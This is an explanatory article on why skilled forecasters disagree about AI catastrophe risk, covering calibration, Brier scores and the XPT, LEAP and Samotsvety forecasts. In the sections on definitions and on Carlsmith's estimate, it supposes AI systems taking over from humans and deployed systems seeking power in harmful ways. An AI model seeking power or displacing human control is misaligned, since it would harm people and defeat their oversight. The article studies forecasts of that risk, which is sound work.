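# Disagreement among skilled forecasters about AGI risk, and what it implies about calibration

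## What makes a forecaster skilled, and what is calibration?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. People with good forecasting records have put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century anywhere from about one in a thousand to one in four, even though they had read much the same arguments and some of them had spent weeks trying to change each other's minds. Governments and funders who want a number to plan around can therefore find a respectable forecaster who supports almost any estimate. The disagreement is also hard for the theory of forecasting to explain, because probabilities so far apart might all come from sound judgement, or some of these people might be miscalibrated. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from forecasting tournaments about short-range politics.

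### How the tournaments found superforecasters

Research on forecasting skill began with a disagreement among experts. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war held opposing views about how it was going and what would happen next. The economist Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock collected checkable predictions from a growing number of experts, waited, and in 2005 published his finding that the specialists barely beat chance. People forecasting outside their own field did no worse than those who claimed expertise in it. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) attribute this partly to a lack of practice, incentives and feedback.

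From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project recruited thousands of volunteers, who made over a million forecasts on more than 500 events. The questions covered pandemics, changes of leadership, negotiations and economic shifts, and each had a checkable answer. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012.

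The tournament's questions were also short-term. The 199 questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418 days (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

After the first year the researchers took the most accurate 2% of their forecasters, 60 people, and put them in five elite teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters, and the researchers picked more in the same way at the end of each later year. Mellers and colleagues found that the first group's scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if their first-year scores had been luck. On an error scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week a question was open, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last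 week they averaged 0.07, against 0.26. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

The superforecasters spent the second year in teams with other superforecasters, so their scores that year reflect both their own lasting ability and the benefit of skilled teammates. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports slightly weaker persistence. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, which is far more than luck would produce, though there was some regression to the mean.

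Studies of AI risk recruit from this pool. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute has repeated since 2025 with experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts someone as a superforecaster if they placed in the top 2% in some year of the IARPA tournament or were very accurate on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site whose owner promotes its best performers to superforecaster. Most qualified through the tournament, so they earned the title on questions about world politics that closed a decade or more ago. The studies compare superforecasters with domain experts, whom researchers recruit for their knowledge of a subject, usually AI or AI risk, rather than for a forecasting record.

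### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 20% of the events they give a 20% chance should happen, and likewise for every other probability they use. Resolution is a separate strength. It measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, by giving different probabilities to groups of events that turn out to have different frequencies. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25.

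(The IARPA tournaments used an older form that adds the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. A 90% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.02 there and 0.01 here. If the event does not happen, the scores are 1.62 and 0.81.)

Suppose a forecaster answers ten questions, saying 20% to five of them and 80% to the other five.

| Stated probability | Questions | Events that happened | Frequency | Sum of squared errors |
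|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.80 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |

The errors add up to 2.20, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.22. On its own that number does not reveal what the forecaster did well or badly. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

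Of the N forecasts, nₖ have probability fₖ. The predicted events happened with frequency oₖ in that group and o overall. The three parts are, in order, (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)², (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)², and o(1 − o).

For the ten questions, the calibration error comes entirely from the 80% group, where only 60% of the events happened. It is 5 × (0.8 − 0.6)² ÷ 10, or 0.02. Four of the ten events happened, so the overall frequency, or base rate, is 40%. One group's frequency is 20 points below the base rate and the other's is 20 points above, so the resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. The uncertainty, which no forecaster can change because it depends only on the questions, is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The Brier score is therefore 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22, the same as before.

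A second forecaster knows that about 40% of such events happen and says 40% for all ten. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, unlike the first, but has zero resolution, because all the forecasts fall into one group. The resulting Brier score is 0.24, so the first forecaster had the better Brier score despite being overconfident. Someone who read only the second forecaster's answers would learn nothing about which of the ten events to prepare for. Good calibration therefore shows less skill than it seems to, since on familiar kinds of question anyone can achieve it by looking up how often such events happen.

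Mellers and colleagues found in 2014 that superforecasters were better calibrated than trained forecasters in ordinary teams, and attributed much of their overall advantage to resolution. Ordinary participants were also fairly well calibrated. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3 percentage points, or 1 point for people with both training and a team. Overconfidence was concentrated in the most extreme forecasts. In the 2014 analysis, events given a 100% chance during the first fifth of the time a question was open happened only about 70% of the time.

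A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, where lower scores are better, is proper because someone who believes an event has probability p but states q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

Scores on different sets of questions are hard to compare because the uncertainty term differs. Harford's example is ForecastBench, a project that currently rates the best AI forecasting systems level with superforecasters, at 68.8 against 68.9 on its index. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the project has to adjust for difficulty with a statistical estimate.

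Skill at forecasting rare events is also hard to measure. If something happens once in a thousand times, a forecaster who always says 0.1% has a Brier score of about 0.0010, and one who always says 1%, which is ten times too high, has a score of about 0.0011. Telling them apart takes a very long run of questions. A record built on questions about elections and ceasefires, where probabilities of 10% or 60% are common, is therefore weak evidence about whether someone's 0.1% should have been 1%.

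### Why one forecast cannot be calibrated

In September 2011 the tournament asked whether government forces in the South or East China Sea would be involved in a lethal confrontation by the end of December. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams averaged 1.44 on the scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Untrained people working alone also did badly, but slightly better, at 1.31.

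The stabbing alone can't show whether the teams were miscalibrated. Calibration is a match between probabilities and frequencies, and a single event doesn't give a meaningful frequency. If such clashes happen in one period out of five, a forecaster who says 20% every time is calibrated, but will still look badly wrong in one period out of five. A forecast of 20% scored badly on this occasion, but that doesn't show that 20% was wrong. Only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% can be refuted by a single outcome. In practice, researchers have to group nearby forecasts before they can compute a frequency. Mellers and colleagues used bins about five percentage points wide.

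Calibration is always measured over some set of questions, and the choice of set can change the result. Suppose someone gives 50% to each of twenty events, ten about elections and ten about technology, and all the election events happen but none of the technology events do. Their calibration is perfect over all twenty questions but terrible over either group of ten. Calling someone "well calibrated" therefore means that they were well calibrated on certain questions over a certain period. For superforecasters, those were mostly geopolitical questions that closed within months.

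A probability for an AI catastrophe by 2100 can eventually be checked against only one outcome, so anyone who calls it miscalibrated has to say which other forecasts to group it with. That choice is itself disputed, because people who disagree about AI also disagree about what AI resembles. Two people can also both be calibrated over the same set of questions while giving very different probabilities for one of them, though establishing how far apart they can be requires a proof.

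### What the forecasts are forecasts of

People often trade a single number for "AI risk", but the studies ask about several different events, and the probabilities are not interchangeable.

The mildest outcome is the arrival of the technology, whether or not it causes harm. There is no agreed test for AGI, so each study defines its own. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asks whether more than half of the LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so in what year. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked about "powerful AI", which exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, a higher bar than matching people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds humans at cognitive work generally, is a higher bar still, so forecast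 dates for the three can't be used interchangeably.

Takeover means that control over what happens passes from people to AI systems. Rosenberg and colleagues approached it by asking participants for the year in which they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future and held at least as much power over humans as humans held over other species in 2023. This could happen without anyone dying, and the researchers note that not every participant would consider it bad.

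Outcomes that involve mass death have more precise definitions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Ten percent of today's population is about 800 million people. In a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar, the median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The same people therefore seem more than five times as worried when the question is about catastrophe rather than extinction.

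An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a collapse without recovery. Rosenberg and colleagues count a collapse if it begins before 2100 and keeps either the human population below one million or the world's annual output below $1 trillion, in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years. That output is about a hundredth of the world economy in 2022. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A consistent forecaster can never give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, because existential catastrophe includes extinction. No such rule applies to takeover and a 10% death toll, since either can happen without the other.

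### The puzzle

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's forecasts much. In the spring of 2023 the institute tried again with an "adversarial collaboration" between 22 people chosen because they disagreed. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in the skeptical group and 20% in the concerned group.

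One easy way to settle the disagreement is to trust the group with the better forecasting record. Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were domain experts. All eleven members of the concerned group were domain experts, whom the researchers found through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. On this view, the skeptics have shown that they can forecast well, while the concerned group was chosen for its knowledge of the subject, possibly by people who already agreed with it.

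Track record does not neatly separate forecasters who give low estimates of AI risk from those who give high ones. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent competitive record, and Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, both gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The commenter acknowledged that this sample was tiny and confounded. Even so, forecasters with strong records on short-range questions can consider an AI catastrophe very unlikely or a serious possibility, and the superforecasters' record contains no resolved question that resembles this one.

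## How far apart are the forecasts, and has the gap changed since 2022?

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, gives the clearest comparison of superforecasters and experts on AI risk. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some accounts, including Hadshar's summary, swap those two numbers, but the same summary shows that 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI-caused extinction, so there must have been more than 80. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and 15 in long-run risks to humanity generally. The rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks.

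Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, so each side had to address the other's arguments before revising its forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning. For forecasts beyond 2030, which nobody could check soon, they also rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers.

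These were the median forecasts for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts were also more pessimistic about risks from all causes combined. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts' figure was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%.

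The size of the gap on AI depends on how it is measured. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about 8 times the superforecasters', and the ratio rises to 37 for 2050 and 200 for 2030. In percentage points, the gap shrinks for nearer dates, from 2.6 points for 2100 to about 0.02 points for 2030. The gap in points matters for estimating expected deaths. The ratio is a better guide to how differently the two groups read the evidence, and by that measure they disagreed most about the near future.

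Experts also gave much higher numbers than superforecasters on subjects other than AI. The nuclear experts' median for extinction through nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Part of the gap on AI might therefore come from a general difference in how specialists and generalists treat extreme outcomes, or in who becomes a specialist in them. The 3% figure comes from only 29 AI experts, who were not a random sample of people who work on AI. About 42% of all the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

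### The spread within each group

Individual forecasts differ far more than the group medians do. The highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding estimates of exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty, so the lowest of these were below the superforecaster median of about one in 260.

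A ratio of 100 billion is less informative than it sounds. Forecasts of one in a billion and one in a trillion both mean that the event will not happen, and no realistic record of forecasts could distinguish them. The upper end of the range matters more. Superforecasters had all qualified as exceptionally accurate, and their median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2030, about eight years away, was one in a million. Yet at least one of them started the tournament at 21.9%.

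The 15 experts on long-run risks in general agreed with each other most, but their estimates for 2100 still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred, and they too disagreed widely about 2030. Superforecasters agreed less, so their median estimate of the risk, though low, is a poor guide to what any individual superforecaster thinks.

### Strong forecasters who gave high numbers

While the XPT was still running, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published a much higher estimate. It gave a 25% chance of "misaligned AI takeover" by 2100, meaning takeover by AI systems with goals their makers did not intend. This estimate was conditional on no other catastrophe first preventing the development of APS systems, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's term for AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position.

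Eleven members gave estimates, ranging from 3% to 91.5%. To combine them, the group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). If two people say 5% and 50%, their odds are 1/19 and 1. The geometric mean is the square root of 1/19, or about 0.23, which converts back to a probability of 19%. An ordinary average would give 27.5%.

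Most of Samotsvety's members had earned their places through accuracy on public forecasting sites, and a few were also superforecasters. But some strong forecasters had joined through social connections, which the group said tilted it towards effective altruism. The five members who had not been highly engaged in that movement before joining had a combined estimate of 14%. Most members had at least read Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings, so they had probably given its argument more attention than a typical XPT superforecaster had. That could mean they understood the risk better, or equally that one way of framing it had influenced them too much.

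Comparing 25% with the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% exaggerates the disagreement, because a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. Both groups also answered a question that assumed AGI would arrive by 2070, which allows a closer comparison. The definitions of AGI were nearly the same in both cases, covering cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would.

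| Assuming AGI by 2070 | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2200 | 3% |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2200 | 7% |
| Samotsvety, all eleven | Existential catastrophe from AI | 38% |
| Samotsvety, the five less involved in effective altruism | Existential catastrophe from AI | 23% |

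Within the XPT, assuming AGI brings the two sides closer. Respondents to this follow-up survey had earlier given median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 0.225% (superforecasters) and 2% (AI experts), a ratio of 9. Once they assumed AGI, the ratio fell to 6 for extinction by 2100 and to a little over 2 for extinction by 2200. Some of the original gap therefore came from doubts about whether AGI would arrive in time to matter.

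Samotsvety's forecast remains far above both. Its question had no end date and covered every kind of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, though how much broader is a matter of opinion. The 2023 adversarial collaboration counted permanent collapse as well as extinction, but one commenter thought even that definition covered only about a quarter of the takeover scenarios they would call existential catastrophes. A quarter of Samotsvety's 38% is about 10%, still three times the median superforecaster's figure for 2200. Even the lowest answer within Samotsvety, 4%, was higher than that median. The different questions explain much of the gap between these two groups of skilled forecasters, but they do not seem to explain all of it.

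### How much depends on the question

The severity of the outcome can change a forecast more than the choice of forecaster does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports LEAP forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. In the same wave, the experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 at 2%, about one-thirtieth of their figure for the smaller event.

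*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to be more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. Their threshold was relatively low. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, but their threshold was 800 million deaths. A headline could call either event an "AI catastrophe", but the two forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because $100 billion in losses is far milder than 800 million deaths.

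Comparisons by careful researchers can have the same problem. Hadshar's summary lists an estimate of about 14% from Carlsmith beside the XPT's forecasts of a 10% death toll. Carlsmith's number is the product of four steps:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

The steps are that people can build APS systems by 2070, that they have strong incentives to do so, that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy, and that some deployed systems then seek power in harmful ways. The last step's example of harm is more than $1 trillion of damage, with no reference to deaths. Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe.

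Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the usual source for the claim that the risk is one in four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as putting the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. That statement gives no date or death toll and doesn't mention extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) nevertheless describes his more recent 25% estimate as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades, and contrasts it with the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050. Amodei is surely more worried than the median expert, but a 25% chance of extinction would be a much stronger claim than the one quoted, which is too vague to show how much of the difference is real.

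"P(doom)" is a slang term for the probability of an AI disaster, and it has no agreed definition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses that range from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to nearly 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Differing definitions could easily explain a gap between, say, 5% and 15%, but no plausible difference in definition could explain the full range.

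The wording of a question can change people's forecasts even when the outcome stays the same. The XPT's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages, but roughly a million times lower among others who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The second version changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear which mattered. Wording probably affects superforecasters and experts much less, because superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities and most experts had already formed a view on extinction. But the organisers did not run this experiment on either group, and an effect a thousandth as large would still rival the gap between them.

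Wording did affect the XPT superforecasters' answers on other subjects. They gave about a 20% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligence, would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In the follow-up survey, which defined AGI by its effect on human labour, the median forecast for AGI by 2070 was 13%. A later date should make AGI more likely, so either they expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard than the economic definition, or the two answers are inconsistent.

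### A vote share that looked like a probability

LEAP's first report contained a mistake of this kind. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

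The question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Readers pointed out that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had originally described it differently, and the corrected text says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

A predicted share of votes is different from the probability of winning. A forecaster who expects 23% of the panel to say "rapid" in 2030 could put the probability that at least half will say it anywhere from 0% to 46%. The probability is zero if the forecaster is certain that the share will be exactly 23%. It is 46% if the forecaster sees a 46% chance that exactly half the panel will say "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody will, since the expected share is then 0.46 × 50% = 23%.

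The two quantities are equal only if the panel is certain to be unanimous, making the share either 0% or 100%. That is unlikely, because its members already disagree about AI and would have to judge which of three detailed scenarios the world most resembles. The 23% is still some evidence of how fast experts expect AI to advance, but it isn't comparable to a lab leader's stated probability of human-level AI by 2030.

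### Where the two groups stood in 2026

LEAP drew its experts from a wider field than the XPT did. At its launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters. The experts' professions explained very little of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of professions on every suitable question, and 32 of the 408 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone.

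By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than experts did. LEAP's April–May survey wave defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

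Those years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. Suppose a forecaster gives that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Their chance of AGI by 2050 is then half of 80%, or 40%. Their chance would pass 50% later, probably in the second half of the 2050s, given that the experts' 75% point was 2065.

The superforecasters also expected faster progress than the experts toward a nearer-term milestone, an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Their median forecast was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

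LEAP had already asked in summer 2025 how much AI would affect society by 2040, and it repeated the question in this wave. Panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" at level 7, electricity is a "technology of the century" at level 8 and agriculture is at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the average forecast rose as follows:

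| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. The superforecasters' most common top choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" nine months later. But most people changed their forecasts only a little. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

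This scale measures how important AI will be, so superforecasters can move much closer to the experts on it without moving closer on whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 58% of experts.

On that question, the LEAP experts' medians in May and June 2026 were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. These forecasts did not assume any particular rate of AI progress, though the panel's answers depend heavily on that rate. The institute's summary of the wave gives no matching figures for superforecasters. The superforecasters' forecast of 70% for the smaller harm event shows that they take accidents and attacks involving AI at least as seriously as the experts do, but a forecast about an event that kills 50 people is weak evidence of what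 they would forecast for one that kills 800 million.

### Disagreement between people and doubt within them

Individual forecasters often disagree even where LEAP's groups agree. The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in at least half of the 2040 sales revenue from drugs newly approved in the United States, while the quarter with the lowest expected 10% or less. Many forecasters were also unsure of their own numbers, so LEAP asked for a range as well as a central estimate. Across all the questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues estimated that 51% of the total variation in forecasts came from differences between forecasters and 49% from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

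The usual way to split variation like this is to add two variances:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of their central estimates

Suppose one expert thinks AI will assist with 10% of work hours in 2030 and another thinks 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each expert's own variance is 5², or 25. The two central estimates are each 5 points from their average of 15%, so the variance between them is also 25, or half of the total. Each expert considers the other's central estimate quite unlikely, because it is two standard deviations from their own. A reader who consulted only one of them would see about half of the total variance.

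The 51% figure applies to quantities such as electricity use and work hours, and it shouldn't be carried over to catastrophe. A yes-or-no forecast of p has a variance of p(1 − p), which already contains a lot of uncertainty. The final medians of the two camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were 0.12% and 20%. If two people gave those forecasts, their average would be about 10%, so the total variance would be about 0.09. The variance between them would be 0.0994², or about 0.01, which is only 11% of the total. By this measure, one of the widest disagreements in the field would look minor, although one estimate is more than 160 times the other.

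### Which changes since 2022 are real?

The shift on the Technological Richter Scale is the best evidence of change because the same people answered the same question twice, so the superforecasters' larger shift cannot come from a change in membership or wording. However, the comparison covers only nine months, and the panelists who stayed may differ from those who left.

Timelines are harder to compare. In 2022 the median XPT superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. In 2026 the LEAP superforecasters' medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. The newer definition of AGI is easier to meet because it leaves out physical work. The groups also differ, though both came from the same small pool of superforecasters. Still, the probability roughly tripled for a date 23 years earlier. A rise that large probably reflects a real change of mind, though nobody can say how large the change would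 have been on a single fixed question.

AI experts in the XPT gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% to almost the same event four years later. The institute asked different experts, which is a simpler explanation for the drop than experts becoming much less worried while AI was advancing quickly. The XPT's 30 AI experts came from a pool with strong links to effective altruism and existential-risk research, while LEAP's panel includes large numbers of economists, academic computer scientists and policy specialists. On catastrophe from any cause by 2100, LEAP's experts gave 10%, which is close to the 9% that superforecasters gave in the XPT and half of what the XPT's experts gave. Much of the reported gap between experts and superforecasters may therefore reflect the particular kind of expert the XPT surveyed.

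A fixed end date also makes forecasts from different years harder to compare, because the time left keeps shrinking. The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% when about eight years remained, and LEAP's experts put it at 0.3% with about four and a half years left. Spread evenly over the time remaining, those forecasts come to about 0.04% a year in 2022 and 0.07% a year in 2026. The newer panel therefore saw a higher annual risk for the rest of this decade, even though it saw a lower risk for the century.

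For these reasons, the published medians cannot show whether superforecasters' and experts' forecasts of catastrophe itself have moved closer together. LEAP plans to continue until 2028 and could measure that change directly by asking the same panelists the 2026 catastrophe questions again.

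## What happened when the two sides tried to persuade each other?

The XPT rewarded participants for persuasive reasoning and for predicting other participants' answers, which gave everyone a reason to learn how the other side thought. Karger and colleagues found that the discussions still barely changed either group's forecasts. Participants could win both rewards without changing their own forecasts, since the reward for persuasion went only to the person making the argument.

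In July 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33%, offered the explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He argued that a couple of months of discussion, with many other questions to answer, probably wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them.

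An account by Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, supports this. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions and encouraged them to cover more, which left little time for each question. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality, but that person probably had other doubts that never came up.

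Rosenberg and colleagues note that other readers suspected the reverse, that the experts might have spent too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful skeptics. If either explanation were right, more contact should have brought the groups closer together.

### Eight weeks on a single question

By the time Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had finished a study that tests both suspicions. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. It ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023, with 11 skeptical and 11 concerned participants. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

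The researchers chose the skeptics from XPT participants who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% and had stood out for reasoning well and working collaboratively. For the concerned group, they wanted people likely to give a probability above 10%. They used the funder's recommendations and also looked elsewhere for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several of the people they found had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the concerned group included experienced forecasters.

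Participants could work 3 to 10 paid hours a week. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics also had more to study. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, during which each had to summarise the other's view. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussion on the project's online forum turned combative.

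This was a good test of Alexander's objection, because the skeptics got a long and well-supported introduction to the case for worrying. It was a weaker test of the idea that the experts needed to hear more from skeptics, since the concerned participants spent less than half as much time and had no matching reading list.

These were the forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI:

| | Skeptical, start | Skeptical, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
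|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they became more worried as a group. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error.

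The fall in the concerned group's median is weak evidence that debate persuaded the group, because it came from one person. The participant in the middle of the group moved from 25% to 20%, and without that change the median would have stayed at 25%. This participant said they moved because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before the project began, and regulators and the public were starting to respond.

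Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six, including the one with the median forecast, cited regulation or growing public concern. A fourth credited the project's discussions, which had made it seem more likely that AI could take over without humanity going extinct. A fifth had found evidence that the arrival of modern humans was less disastrous for other human species than the participant had thought, and the sixth gave no reason. The arguments had some effect, but news from outside the project seems to have mattered at least as much.

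One skeptic started with a forecast of one in a hundred million, then estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to become more worried on average should already be more worried, so the skeptic raised the forecast tenfold, and later tenfold again.

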